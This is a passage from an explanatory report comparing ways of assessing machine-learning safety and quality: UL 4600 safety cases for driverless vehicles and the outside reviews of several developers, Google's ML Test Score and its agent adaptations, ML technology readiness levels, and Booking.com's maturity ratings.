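### Requirements for ML components

Machine learning takes up a small part of the standard. UL lists the effects of inaccurate, incomplete or biased training data as in scope, along with misleading sensor readings and imprecise simulations.

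*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) gives more detail, based on the draft that UL's panel voted on in December 2019. Three of its sections cover sensing, perception and machine learning. To support a claim that the vehicle perceives its surroundings acceptably well, a developer must provide at least two measures:

- the false negative rate, which covers real objects that the system misses
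- the false positive rate, which covers "ghost" objects that are not there.

The developer decides how to run the tests and can add other measures. The first edition was nearly identical to this draft, but UL revised the requirements for sensors and object tracking in 2022, so the details may have changed.

A developer could report both of these rates, as the draft required, and still hide problems like those SMIRK had with plain shapes and the construction worker.

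AMLAS gives more detailed help with the ML component. In *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, Wagner and Carlan (2024) suggest using York's argument patterns to develop the ML claims within the vehicle's safety case.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600 is stronger than AMLAS on monitoring. The standard relies on safety performance indicators (SPIs). Unlike test results collected before launch, which developers use to support a claim in the safety case, SPIs are measurements that show when the claim may be false.

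Fratrik and Nneji (2020), presenting the standard for Edge Case to a mining safety group, listed three things for SPIs to check:

- whether the system behaves safely
- whether the assumptions in the safety case are true
- whether data from the field looks as expected.

When an indicator raises an alert, the developer has to find the cause, which may lie in the tests, the operating procedures or the training data.

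Wagner and Carlan divide the indicators into lagging and leading ones. Lagging indicators measure harm or something close to it, such as crashes, traffic violations and near misses. Leading indicators measure problems that could lead to harm, such as sensor faults or a rise in the number of objects the system fails to detect.

A new service has to depend mostly on leading indicators. When Aurora (2025) announced its driverless service between Dallas and Houston, its trucks had covered a little over 1,200 miles without a driver. Even if none of those miles involved a crash, that would be weak evidence of safety, because a truck that crashed once every 400 miles on average would still have about a 5% chance of covering 1,200 miles without crashing.

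### Two assessments and no certificate

UL 4600 requires both a self-assessment and an independent assessment. According to Koopman's unofficial guide, *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), experts from the development team judge the technical substance of the safety case in the self-assessment. The independent assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, rather than rechecking whether the evidence is right.

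The assessor can also work for the developer, although Koopman encourages companies to use an outside firm. Koopman wrote the guide before the second edition, in which UL revised the assessment rules and renamed the "self-audit" a "self-assessment".

The assessor's report records how far the developer has met the standard's requirements but does not reveal the contents of the safety case. The developer receives no certificate and does not have to announce the result. As Koopman told Mobility Engineering Technology, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". A company that says it follows UL 4600 may therefore have completed both assessments or only used the prompts as a checklist, and a company may conform in full without saying so.

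### Uber ATG's framework

Uber ATG, Uber's self-driving unit, published its Safety Case Framework in July 2019, more than eight months before the first edition of UL 4600. The unit released the framework under a Creative Commons licence so that others could reuse it. Wagner and Carlan describe Uber ATG as the first organisation to use a safety case for self-driving cars, and report that an Edge Case team independently reviewed the framework before publication.

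Uber ATG did not claim that the framework conformed to UL 4600. An outsider can calculate what share of the standard's requirements the framework addresses, but the percentage is hard to interpret because a simple count gives a missing mandatory point the same weight as a missing recommendation. Salay and colleagues' count of the ISO 26262 techniques had a similar weakness.

A framework is also a plan for a safety case. If it contains a claim that the vehicle perceives pedestrians well enough, it matches the standard's perception topic, even if the company has measured no error rates. The count can also understate conformance, because a company may cover a missing topic in the more detailed levels of its argument, which it keeps private. A conformance percentage for a published framework therefore measures how well its topics match the standard and gives little information about the vehicle's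 safety.

Aurora acquired Uber ATG in 2021 and adopted the framework. According to Wagner and Carlan, Aurora later published the top four levels of its own argument, which rests on five claims:

- The vehicle drives proficiently in normal operation.
- It is fail-safe.
- It can cope with foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events.
- The company continuously evaluates and improves the vehicle and its safety processes.
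- The company is trustworthy.

The last two claims concern the organisation. The AMLAS patterns contain nothing that corresponds to the claim of trustworthiness, because they deal with the component and the work done on it.

### The Open Autonomy framework

Edge Case turned its own experience into a general template, the Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework. The framework's top claim is that the "autonomous driver", the system that drives the vehicle, is safe enough for its operational design domain. Three main arguments support this claim. "Live It Right" covers the company's safety culture and management, "Engineer It Right" covers design and testing, and "Operate It Right" covers what happens on the road.

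Before launching a driverless vehicle, a developer would like to show that it is safer than human drivers, but the crash data that could prove it does not exist yet. Wagner and Carlan's solution, which they call "positive trust balance", is to justify the launch with testing, careful engineering, a good safety culture and a commitment to act on feedback from the road. They warn against setting low initial targets and relying on later software updates to fix the faults.

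To estimate the risk, they use fault trees with a probability at each point. Here is a simple example with invented figures. A truck passes a stopped vehicle on the hard shoulder once every 100 miles. Its perception system misses one such vehicle in 10,000, and a backup system fails to catch one in 100 of those misses. If the failures are independent, the expected rate of dangerous encounters per mile is:

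1/100 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000,000

Suppose the company then finds from fleet data that the perception system misses one stopped vehicle in 1,000. The estimated rate rises to one dangerous encounter in 10 million miles, and the company can respond before anyone is hurt. This estimate is too low if the same patch of fog makes both systems fail, because the calculation assumes that their failures are independent.

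In the PANORover study, Zeller had no way to assign probabilities to such weaknesses. Wagner and Carlan propose starting with a risk budget and correcting it with measurements from simulation and road tests. This makes the fault tree more useful, but its first figures are still estimates.

They also want safety cases to be "live", with each claim linked to the latest test results and software that identifies which parts of the argument a change to the vehicle affects. They admit that developers will need time to get there, and that defining the indicators and automating the analysis is slow and difficult. They leave open how a company should respond when an indicator fails, since grounding the fleet protects the public but stops the service. The case for launching on incomplete data depends heavily on that decision.

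Wagner and Carlan say that the framework came out of years of work with the industry, including support for developers of autonomous trucks and cars. But they don't describe any client's project in detail or report any faults that the framework exposed in a vehicle. They write that they will apply it to use cases "soon". Their paper is good evidence of what experienced consultants think a safety case should contain, but not of how well the framework works.

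They published the first nine levels of the argument because they believed safety should not be a competitive advantage, but they kept the templates for the supporting documents private. UL Standards & Engagement, by contrast, promotes UL 4600 as "a competitive advantage" for companies that deploy autonomous trucks responsibly.

### Combining UL 4600 with ISO 5083

In *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026) recommend using UL 4600 together with ISO 5083, an international specification for designing and testing automated driving systems. They consider ISO 26262 and SOTIF insufficient for vehicles at Levels 3 to 5 of the industry's automation scale. A Level 3 car drives itself but may ask a person to take over, while a Level 5 car never needs a human driver.

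| | UL 4600 | ISO 5083 |
|---|---|---|
| Main contribution | A structured argument supported by evidence | Design, verification and validation of the driving system |
| Breadth | Vehicle, infrastructure and processes | Specific driving features and environments |
| Particular topics | Autonomy functions, tool qualification and safety culture | Risk criteria, validation metrics, cybersecurity and monitoring after launch |

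The combination addresses two limits of UL 4600. The standard sets no risk target, and guidance on risk criteria should help a developer choose and defend one. It also leaves most of information security to other standards, apart from a security plan and some prompts specific to autonomous vehicles. The Open Autonomy framework did not cover cybersecurity either when Edge Case published it. ISO 5083 may also help with ML components, since Simkin's (2021) overview of AI standards listed an annex on AI safety and cybersecurity.

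UL 4600 excludes whether a driver can take over safely, so the manufacturer of a Level 3 vehicle needs separate evidence on drivers. Mudunuri and colleagues' abstract describes how the two documents complement each other but gives no results from a vehicle, so the paper mainly proposes a method.

### Gatik's promise and its first assessment

Gatik, which runs driverless trucks between distribution centres and shops, has made an unusually explicit commitment to UL 4600. Its *Setting a New Standard for Safe, Scalable Driverless Operations* (2024) describes the standard as the foundation of the company's safety case framework. Gatik added more than 700 "safety portfolios" covering its technology, operations and risk management. Edge Case would help build the framework, and TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, would then assess all the portfolios and compliance with UL 4600.

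Gatik promised not to run trucks without a person on board until trusted third parties had reviewed and validated the whole framework. Later in the same announcement, it softened this to validation "to the greatest extent possible".

Gatik also wrote that UL 4600 works by "dictating a level of safety", but the standard does not set one. UL Standards & Engagement nevertheless quotes Gatik's sentence on its website as an example of the standard in use.

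The first results came in April 2025. Automated Warehouse's *Gatik autonomous trucks get safety validation from TUV SUD* reported that Gatik had received "independent validation" for two phases of its assessment. But Gatik (2025) replaced its press release with a corrected version, which describes the review as a "preliminary assessment" of the company's approach and a "progress checkpoint". TÜV SÜD found that the approach met the requirements of TÜV SÜD's own framework for autonomous vehicles. The release describes compliance with the relevant standards as a future step.

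Gatik began driverless deliveries in mid-2025. It says it did so after an independent review of "critical components" of its framework, which is less than the complete validation it had promised. Gatik may have completed further reviews without publicising them, but its announcements do not show that TÜV SÜD checked all 700 portfolios or found that the trucks conformed to UL 4600.

Transportation Today's *Gatik becomes first U.S. company to use fully driverless trucks* reports that Gatik completed 60,000 driverless orders without incident. By the same reasoning as for Aurora's first miles, the true rate is unlikely to be above one incident in 20,000 orders. Orders vary in distance, so this figure cannot be compared directly with crash rates for human drivers.

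### Other outside reviews

Aurora and Torc, which develop long-haul trucks, have also announced outside reviews (Aurora, Business Wire, 2026; Torc, 2025). So have Waymo, which runs driverless taxis (Waymo, 2025), and Outrider, which automates the trucks that move trailers around freight yards (*Outrider releases safety system for driverless yard operations*, Robotics 24/7).

| Developer | Reviewer | What the review covers | Yardstick, as described publicly |
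|---|---|---|---|
| Gatik | TÜV SÜD | Approach to the safety case and functional safety | TÜV SÜD's own framework |
| Aurora | Edge Case | The safety case | "Leading industry standards" and Edge Case's process |
| Waymo | TÜV SÜD | The safety case programme and the remote assistance programme | Industry best practices and standards |
| Torc | Edge Case | The framework and the criteria for evidence, followed later by the evidence itself | An industry consortium's best practices and the Open Autonomy framework |
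| Outrider | TÜV SÜD | Approach to functional safety | Requirements that include testing and the safety case |

These descriptions do not amount to a finding that a vehicle conforms to UL 4600. Several of the reviews examined a company's approach, which an assessor can approve before the evidence exists. Outrider, for example, said it would keep collecting data to show that it had put its approach into practice effectively. Torc's plan most clearly separates approval of the approach from review of the evidence. The company aims to launch in 2027 but says it will not deploy driverless trucks until a third party has endorsed the safety case.

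Aurora promised not to launch until its safety case was complete, and it tracked its progress as a percentage. It reported that the case was 97% "closed" at the end of October 2024, and began driverless deliveries about six months later. The percentage is easy for managers and investors to follow, but it doesn't measure how much risk lies in the remaining 3%, since one unsupported claim about braking could matter more than dozens of finished ones about paperwork.

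In July 2024, before the launch, Aurora announced that TÜV SÜD had audited its safety policies and programmes. Aurora did not hire Edge Case to evaluate the safety case itself until the first quarter of 2026, at least eight months after the trucks started running without drivers. An audit after launch can use experience from the road, but it comes too late to check the decision to launch.

### What the public can read

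Anyone who registers can read UL 4600 online for free, and UL has also released the UL (2019) voting draft for personal use. Developers' safety cases are much harder to see, since the standard does not require developers to show them to the public or to any outside company.

Uber ATG released its framework, Aurora has published four levels of claims, and Edge Case has published nine levels of a template. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) also describes the company's testing, responses to faults and safety performance indicators. These documents show what a developer thinks it has to prove. A reader would also need the detailed results to check whether the developer has proved it, because claims alone, at any level of detail, would not have revealed SMIRK's problem with the construction worker.

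Readers therefore depend on assessors, some of whom have other interests in the outcome. Edge Case's founders helped write UL 4600, and the company assesses Torc's safety case partly against its own Open Autonomy framework. Torc is also the first publicly announced commercial partner for Guardian, Edge Case's AI-based safety software. Edge Case also audited Aurora, which had adopted the Uber framework that Edge Case reviewed in 2019. Nat Beuse, Aurora's chief safety officer, previously ran safety at Uber ATG and sat on the panel that approved UL 4600.

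Others earn money from the standard more directly. Koopman has written a book about it, which the *UL 4600 Guidebook Sample* (2022) previews. UL Solutions, a commercial company separate from the standard's non-profit publisher, sells *UL 4600 Certified Autonomy Safety Professional Training*. According to Koopman's guide, UL Solutions also had a seat on the standard's panel.

An assessor who also supplies the template or the software has a reason to approve of them. These connections do not show that any assessment was lenient, and people who helped write a standard are well placed to notice when a developer has misunderstood it. Gatik's arrangement reduces the conflict of interest, because Edge Case helps build the safety case and a different company, TÜV SÜD, assesses it.

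## The ML Test Score at Google

Google's ML Test Score consists of 28 short tests and produces a single number, so it is far smaller than a UL 4600 safety case. Five Google engineers developed it from their experience with services such as ad click prediction. In *The ML Test Score* (2017), Breck, Cai and colleagues aimed to help teams judge whether a system was ready for production (everyday use by real customers) and to reduce technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts create later.

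### The 28 tests

The tests form four groups of seven. In the table, an "input" (engineers call it a feature) is information the model uses to make a prediction, such as a user's country.

| | Data | Model development | Infrastructure | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A schema records what inputs should look like | Colleagues review the model's code, and the team stores every version | Training twice on the same data gives the same model | The team hears about changes in the systems that supply its data |
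| 2 | Every input improves the predictions | Results in testing match results in real use | Unit tests cover the code that defines the model | Live inputs fit the schema |
| 3 | No input costs more than it is worth | The team has tuned all the training settings | An automated test runs the whole process, from data to live service | Inputs have the same values in training and in use |
| 4 | Inputs obey the project's own rules | The team knows how much an ageing model deteriorates | An automated check approves each model before release | The model in use is not too old |
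| 5 | Privacy controls protect the data | A simpler model does no better | Engineers can follow one prediction step by step | No invalid numbers appear in the model |
| 6 | The team can add new inputs quickly | Quality is good enough in every important subgroup | New models start with a small share of live traffic | Speed and memory use have not worsened |
| 7 | Tests cover the code that creates the inputs | The team has tested for unfair treatment of groups | The team can quickly return to an earlier model | Predictions on live data have not worsened |

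Breck and colleagues also explain how to carry out most of the tests. For the first data test, a team writes a schema, a set of rules that a program can check. For example, an adult's height should be between one and ten feet, and "the" should be the most common word in English text. To write the rules, the team can calculate statistics from its training data and correct them using what it knows about the subject. It can also write down its expectations first and then compare them with the data, so that the data doesn't influence what it expects. The second monitoring test applies the same schema to live inputs.

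The sixth model test checks for local failures that an average can hide. Overall accuracy can rise by 1% while accuracy for one country falls by 50%, often because some of that country's training data was lost or arrived late. The team therefore measures quality separately for groups such as countries, frequent users or film genres. It might block a release if the error rate in any group reaches 5%, or if it has risen by 1% since the previous model. But the team chooses the groups, and SMIRK's developers did not include clothing, so they could have claimed this point without noticing the construction worker.

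For the sixth infrastructure test, engineers run a "canary" release. They first check that the live servers can load the new model, because model code often changes faster than server software, so a new model may rely on an operation that an older server lacks. The new model then handles a small fraction of the traffic alongside the old one. If it works as expected, engineers gradually increase its share.

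The third monitoring test checks for training/serving skew, where an input has one value during training and another in live use. For example, if a team adds an input based on what users are doing at that moment, the old training examples don't contain it. Engineers have to reconstruct it from stored records, probably with different code, which may produce different values. To detect skew, the team logs a sample of live traffic, gives each example an identifier, and compares its inputs with those later used for training. The values should be identical. The team tracks how many inputs differ and how many examples each difference affects.

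### How the lowest total becomes the score

A team earns half a point for running a test by hand, as long as it documents and shares the results. It earns a full point if a system runs the test automatically and repeatedly. Each of the four groups of tests has a maximum of seven points, and the final score is the lowest group total.

Suppose a team scores 4 for data, 3.5 for model development, 3 for infrastructure and 0.5 for monitoring. Its final score is the lowest of these, 0.5, although their average is 2.75. Automating three more data tests would leave the final score at 0.5, while automating one monitoring test that the team does not yet run would raise it to 1.5.

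| Final score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | More a research project than a product |
| Above 0, up to 1 | Some testing, but reliability may have serious gaps |
| Above 1, up to 2 | A first attempt at production quality that needs more investment |
| Above 2, up to 3 | Reasonably tested, with room for more automation |
| Above 3, up to 5 | Strong automated testing and monitoring, suitable for mission-critical systems |
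| Above 5 | Exceptional |

Breck and colleagues chose the minimum because they considered all four groups important and wanted teams to work on all of them. The system in the example might perform well at launch, but its owners could easily miss later problems. They acknowledge that one engineer's work may not change the score, and they did not know how this would affect adoption. They also write that implementing any test will raise the score, but under their rule only a test in the lowest-scoring group does so, and only if no other group has the same score.

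The scale gives manual testing more credit than its descriptions suggest. A team that ran all 28 tests by hand would score 3.5 in every group and 3.5 overall, which falls in the band for strong automated testing.

Every test carries the same weight because Breck and colleagues expected priorities to differ between teams. A team therefore scores as much for adding inputs quickly as for protecting private data, even though Breck and colleagues say privacy should always take precedence when the two conflict.

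"The ML Test Score" reports that its score bands were calibrated against a number of Google's systems and that the band descriptions generally agreed with other impressions of those systems. But it reports no comparison between scores and later failures, so it is unclear whether a system scoring 4 breaks down less often than one scoring 2.

Sculley (2016) presented the first version of the rubric in *What's your ML Test Score?* at a workshop on reliable machine learning. Breck and colleagues gave a full point for a manual test in that version and later changed the scoring, so its scores are not comparable with the 2017 bands.

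### Interviews with 36 teams

Breck and colleagues used the rubric in structured interviews with 36 Google teams, whose products varied widely. No more than 80% of the teams had implemented any single test. But on most tests, at least half the teams had earned some credit, which Breck and colleagues take as a sign that teams find these practices worthwhile.

"The ML Test Score" graphs the average score for each test but does not print the values or any team's final score. Readers cannot work out the final scores from these averages. If one team had 6 points for data and none for monitoring, and another had the reverse, data and monitoring would each average 3, but both teams would have a final score of 0. The study therefore indicates which practices were common at Google, but not how many systems were fit for mission-critical use.

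The check for training/serving skew was among the least common, but Breck and colleagues call it perhaps the most important. Skew had caused problems in many teams' live products, but it is hard to test for. Tests of the whole process were also much less common than most other tests. Those that existed often covered the live service but not training, partly because many teams trained their models with a loose collection of scripts and manual steps.

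Canary releases were common, mainly because many teams already had release software that made them easy. One team without such software tried a canary release once and found it so painful that it vowed never to do another. Breck and colleagues point out that canary releases reveal faults only long after the engineering decisions that caused them, so earlier tests would be better.

A score seems to depend partly on the tools a company provides. To test this idea, Breck and colleagues scored an imaginary system that used TFX, Google's platform for training and releasing models, and followed its standard advice. The system rated as "reasonably tested" even though they had not specified what the product was for. They had not yet scored a real system that used TFX.

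### What the questions brought to light

The interviews uncovered some basic omissions. One team found that a thousand-line code file that created its model's inputs had no tests. Another team, which ran a global service, realised when asked that it could not detect poor predictions confined to one country. Its members had relied heavily on their own experience of using the product, which is weak evidence of how well it works for users unlike themselves.

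One speech team was confident that its system could not be biased because "we just get vectors of numbers". The interviewers asked whether the system worked well for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and whether the people hired to rate its output were diverse. After a long pause, the team agreed that it had not considered these questions and would look into them.

Other teams had assumed that someone else was checking. Several took their data from a much larger service and expected its engineers to notice any faults, although a smaller team may need checks that the larger one does not. Several others delivered their predictions through a larger system and left the monitoring to its engineers. A small component's errors can be lost in the noise of a large system, and if the larger team does notice them, it has to know whom to call. Hospitals and manufacturers can likewise leave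 checks undone because one expects the other to do them.

The interviews prompted some teams to write tests for their input code or to automate checks they had been doing by hand. Some had not heard of Google's existing testing tools. This is good evidence that a checklist can help experienced engineers find gaps in live products without first constructing an argument. The evidence that scoring helps is weaker, since discussing the same 28 questions without scoring the answers might have had the same effect. Breck and colleagues also worked at Google, the company they were assessing, and they do not report whether the teams' scores or products improved afterwards.

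The teams that worked only with images or sound felt that many of the data tests did not apply to them. Breck and colleagues reply that such teams can still inspect their raw data and analyse which parts of it influence the model. This can reveal, for instance, a suspiciously constant background that lets the model infer the right answer.

This objection matters for systems that detect pedestrians or read mammograms and biopsy slides, because their inputs are images. Breck and colleagues give no rule for tests that do not apply. If only three of the seven data tests applied to a team's system, the team's final score could not exceed 3, however well it did in the other sections. To avoid that limit, the team would have to reinterpret the other four tests or leave them out, and its score would then not be comparable with other teams' scores.

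Labels were another difficulty. One team's data was too varied for people to label, so the team wrote a simple rule-based program to produce the labels and trained a model on them. People rated the model as much better than the program, but the rubric has no test for a program that produces labels. A team with few reliable labels also struggles to measure how quickly its model ages, or to check a new model's quality before release.

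### Use outside Google

Published scores from other companies are hard to find. The clearest account of use elsewhere comes from *The Agent Test Score* (2026) by Andrei Varanovich, vice-president of engineering at the health-app company Flo Health. Varanovich describes using the rubric to compare teams, decide which infrastructure to improve, and resist releasing systems that worked only in demonstrations. Its appeal was "a single number that made invisible debt visible". Varanovich gives no scores and does not say where the teams worked.

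*An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (2023) counted the types of test in nine open-source projects outside Google. All nine tested their model and input data in some way, but only three had regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work. These counts cannot be converted into ML Test Scores because the study did not award points for manual or automated testing.

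Other authors use the rubric mainly as a reference. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021) recommends it for one of its reviews, and the Carnegie Mellon lecture *Automating and Testing ML Pipelines* includes the 2017 paper as required reading. This shows that the rubric is well known, but not how many companies score their systems with it.

The largest change since 2017 is in the systems people want to score. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) notes that the rubric was designed for traditional machine learning and does not address problems specific to generative AI. Two adaptations now cover AI agents, which use a language model to choose and carry out actions such as sending an email or issuing a refund.

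Varanovich keeps the four groups, the points and the minimum rule, but replaces training data with "context", meaning the instructions, documents and other information an agent receives for each request. The schema test becomes a check that a retrieved document is relevant, or that another program has returned data rather than an error message. Varanovich also writes that Google teams with a good framework for whole-process tests "scored far higher", but Breck and colleagues report no such comparison, only the score of their imaginary TFX system.

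Platform Engineering's *The Agent Reliability Score* also has 28 tests worth up to one point each, but adds up all the points. A system with full marks in three groups and none in monitoring would score 21 out of 28, which Platform Engineering classes as "production foundations". Under the minimum rule, the same marks would give 0, the score of a research project. Platform Engineering advises readers to pay more attention to the balance between groups than to the total, but a manager who sees only the total will miss the gap. Platform Engineering also reports that most organisations score between 5 and 12 on their first assessment, but gives no data.

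Several of the new tests address harmful actions more directly than the originals. They include limits on what an agent may spend, a check that it has permission before it acts, and a way to stop it within a minute. Platform Engineering also links one test to a case in which a tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages after its chatbot misinformed a grieving customer about a discount. Platform Engineering believes checking the chatbot's source material would have prevented the mistake, but it did not test this.

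### Engineering practice without hazards

None of the original 28 tests involves identifying a hazard or deciding how much harm is acceptable. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) describes the ML Test Score as a measure of a system's "engineering hygiene", and *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes it as a measure of how well a team has tested its system. A team must check that a model's quality is sufficient before releasing it, but the team decides what counts as sufficient. Breck and colleagues suggest basing monitoring limits on the system's quality at launch, so a product that was unsafe at launch could pass every later check if it didn't change.

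"The ML Test Score" draws its examples from services where a mistake usually does little harm. Its rubric is mainly for supervised models that are retrained continuously and respond immediately over the internet, though it describes most of the tests as also suitable for models that are updated less often. When a canary release goes wrong in advertising, a small share of users see less relevant advertisements for a while, whereas with a new pedestrian detector, a small share of cars might fail to brake. Engineers would need evidence that the detector was safe before the canary release began, and earning the rubric's point for having a canary process would not provide that evidence.

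The rubric also leaves out general software practice, such as ordinary unit testing and a well-defined release process, because Breck and colleagues cover only what is specific to machine learning. A team could therefore score 7 without having much of the surrounding software assessed. But the rubric gives teams practical detail that AMLAS lacks, particularly on monitoring, where it lists seven things to watch and suggests how to measure each one.

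## Readiness levels, company maturity frameworks and process capability ratings

The ML Test Score rates the tests around a single system. Other graded schemes rate how close a technology is to use, how well a company looks after the systems it runs, or how capably a supplier carries out its development work. A product could be unsafe despite a good rating on any of these schemes. They can still help with safety if their reviews expose gaps that could leave a hazard unnoticed or uncontrolled.

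### Ten levels from idea to product

NASA engineers use technology readiness levels to describe how far a new technology is from flight. In *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues adapted the levels to machine learning and made them less demanding than the spacecraft version. Their levels apply to a model, a data pipeline, a software module or a combination of these, which is reviewed before it moves to the next level.

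| Level | Stage | What reviewers look for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First principles | Sound mathematics and a new or useful idea |
| 1 | Goal-oriented research | Rigorous early experiments on sample data |
| 2 | Proof of principle | Reproducible results that support the research claims |
| 3 | System development | Good software practice, clear interfaces and version control |
| 4 | Proof of concept | A demonstration on real data, with its limits, privacy and security |
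| 5 | ML capability | Completed research checks and agreed product requirements |
| 6 | Application development | Product-quality code and compliance with regulations |
| 7 | Integration | Data pipelines and test suites |
| 8 | Flight-ready | Evidence for every technical and product requirement |
| 9 | Deployment | Continued good performance, at regular intervals |

The review panel grows as the work advances. At level 0 the head of the research team reviews the work alone. Engineers join at level 3, and by level 8 the panel represents everyone with a stake in the product. The team records its progress on a "TRL Card", which lists the technology's owners, data, test results, assumptions, ethical checks and intended use. Engineers who take over a model can then see what the researchers assumed.

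A system is only as ready as its least ready part, much as the lowest group total determines the ML Test Score. Technologies can also move down the scale, which Lavin and colleagues call a "switchback". Any change to a component in use sends it back to level 7 or lower. This rule is useful for retrained models, because their earlier safety evidence may no longer apply.

### A vision model for brain tissue and metal surfaces

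One of the reported projects began at level 0, where the researchers found that a model working in hyperbolic space, a kind of curved space, could sort unlabelled data by its natural hierarchy. At level 2 they tested the idea on synthetic images and found that the model could also pick out unusual ones.

Between levels 3 and 5, the team decided that the model would help pathologists look for cancer in brain tissue and help factory inspectors find defects in metal surfaces. The reviews at this stage added product requirements that users be able to interpret the results, see how confident the model was, and contribute their own expertise.

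The reviews also raised a concern about feedback loops. Pathologists might give the model mostly the slides they found difficult, and retraining it on those slides would make the training data unrepresentative of ordinary cases. Domain experts steered the team towards performance measures that mattered to users. For example, the usual balance between false alarms and misses did not suit some rare cases, and the team found its hierarchical classification of anomalies useful for these.

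The factory product went on to reach level 9, where the team learned that differences between sites upset the balance between false alarms and misses. The team added a check for this to its automated release process. The medical product went to a pharmaceutical company for integration into the company's own software, and Lavin and colleagues report no results from clinical use.

They do print part of a card for the medical product, "Neuropathology Copilot v1.0", at level 4. It lists an accuracy above 97% on the five main types of brain cancer and requires a human expert to take part. It also states the assumption that images in use come from exactly the same sensors as the training images. If the source changes, the team has to retrain the whole model. The card names the product's owner and reviewer as "S. Wozniak" and "S. Jobs", so it is probably at least partly a mock-up.

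The sensor assumption points to a possible safety gap, because the model might start to miss cancers if a hospital replaced its scanner. Under AMLAS, the team would log such an assumption at Stage 6 and plan how to monitor it. The card records the assumption and a remedy, but the published part doesn't identify who would notice a new scanner. It also doesn't connect the 97% to the number of cancers the product could safely miss. Similarly, the reviewers recognised that the feedback loop could make the model go wrong but did not trace this to patient harm.

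A second vision project, a phone app that sorts rubbish for recycling, started at level 4 because it used an existing recognition model. The project's cards showed early on that some kinds of rubbish were too rare in the photographs. The team generated synthetic images to fill the gaps and used statistical tests to compare them with real ones. As in Siemens' train project, it remains open whether the synthetic images were close enough to real ones. Two sets of images can have similar statistics and still differ in a detail the model relies on, though in this app the resulting error would probably only put an item in the wrong bin.

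Lavin and colleagues call their approach "proven", and their projects show that teams can use its readiness levels from early theory to a working product. But they are describing their own scheme, and they had no similar project without the levels for comparison. They argue, for instance, that teams without the scheme's reviews often discover the need for confidence scores only in late testing. This is plausible, but their account cannot show how often the reviews changed the outcome.

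### Rating the systems at Booking.com

The travel company Booking.com runs hundreds of ML systems for tasks such as recommendations, translation and fraud detection. Its framework rates each system separately because a company's systems can differ widely in maturity.

In *Best Practices for Machine Learning Systems*, Chouliaras, Kiełczewski and colleagues (2023) first defined quality for the company by dividing it into seven characteristics, such as robustness and responsibility, and then into narrower attributes. They collected 41 useful practices from a survey of the company's engineers and scientists. After a lecture and a quiz, thirteen practitioners rated how much each practice contributes to each attribute.

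A practice that fully "addresses" an attribute counts for 24 points, enough to cover it. A strong contribution counts for 6, an ordinary one 2 and a weak one 1. Good documentation covers "understandability" on its own, while a team relying on weak contributions would need 24 of them. These scores help a team choose what to do next, although they are the opinions of 13 people at one company.

Castelli, Chouliaras and Goldenberg (2025), in *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality*, turned a refined version of this model into a rating. They set requirements for 25 attributes. Under accuracy, for example, a system meets the minimal requirement if it beats a simple baseline, and the full one if the team also validates its input data. Meeting the full requirement leaves no gap and scores 0, meeting only the minimal one leaves a small gap and scores 1, and meeting neither leaves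 a large gap and scores 2. The quality score is:

100 × (1 − total of the gap values / (2 × number of attributes))

With 25 attributes, each small gap lowers the score by two points and each large gap by four. The system also receives a maturity level from 1 to 5, each with a fixed set of requirements. The level can reveal a serious omission that the score would hide. For example, a system that is perfect except that no team is responsible for it scores 96 out of 100 but does not reach even level 1, because every level requires an owner.

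The company's software does most of the rating. Once a month it reads a central registry of ML systems and identifies the gaps, although people still have to judge whether the code is readable and modular. Department leaders receive a report that compares their systems with the company average.

Some engineers objected that thresholds for testing and retraining were arbitrary. Castelli and colleagues replied that they had taken the thresholds from common industry practice or from the distribution of results across the company's own systems. The second method compares a system with the company's other systems but cannot establish that those are good enough.

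### Orphaned models and stale predictions

The most basic gap was in ownership. Some teams did not know that they owned a system, often because they had inherited it automatically when another team dissolved. Others had nobody with the skills to maintain theirs. Some systems were registered to a senior manager who had no technical knowledge of them.

One model suggested departure airports to people booking flights. When one of its data sources broke, it began to suggest the most popular airport in the data set. Three teams shared responsibility for the website feature, the model and the data, and a review found gaps in ownership, monitoring, testing and robustness. Castelli and colleagues believe that closing these gaps would have revealed the fault sooner.

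The reviewers also found production systems with no scheduled retraining and compared them with cheap, simple alternatives in A/B experiments, which show different versions to different groups of users. In most cases the simple version did no worse, although the original systems had beaten simple baselines when they were new. The company now repeats such comparisons periodically. Similar experiments on systems without a clear owner led it to remove dozens of them, and in some cases business results improved without the old system.

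Monitoring was another major gap. Booking.com built a central monitoring platform, which Castelli and colleagues expected to cover every system without extra work by the teams. The platform would raise alarms, but somebody would still have to respond to them, and the airport model had no clear owner.

Some improvements are easy to verify. One team cut its model's training time from seven hours to less than one without losing performance, and another cut a 20-hour search for good training settings to less than an hour. Average quality scores also rose across the company, though part of the increase may come from removing old, low-scoring systems. Removals cannot explain the whole increase, because every system in the voluntary rollout improved over successive assessments.

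Unlike Breck and colleagues, Castelli and colleagues report a link between scores and results. They found that old systems with low scores had less effect on the business over time, while high-scoring systems kept theirs. The scoring method partly builds in this link, because it includes experiments on effectiveness and a comparison of revenue with costs. The link also concerns commercial value, which a system can keep while harming some of its users.

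None of the gaps that Castelli and colleagues describe is clearly a safety gap. A traveller who sees the wrong airport can choose another. The same omissions would be dangerous elsewhere, for example if nobody owned a hospital's dosing model, but the framework has no way to tell the two cases apart. It expects level 5 of "critical" systems, level 3 of other systems in use and level 1 of experiments. A system is critical if any of the following applies:

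- It receives more requests than about two-thirds of the company's production systems.
- More than four teams or products depend on it.
- It generates more than 1% of the company's yearly revenue.
- It has strategic importance.

Unless managers declared it strategically important, a model that warned a few technicians about gas leaks might meet none of these conditions and so need only level 3. The framework does address some harms, since every level requires a check for unfair bias and compliance with data rules. Castelli and colleagues intend the standard levels for large organisations without safety-critical applications and suggest that others set stricter ones.

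### Levels based on what other teams do

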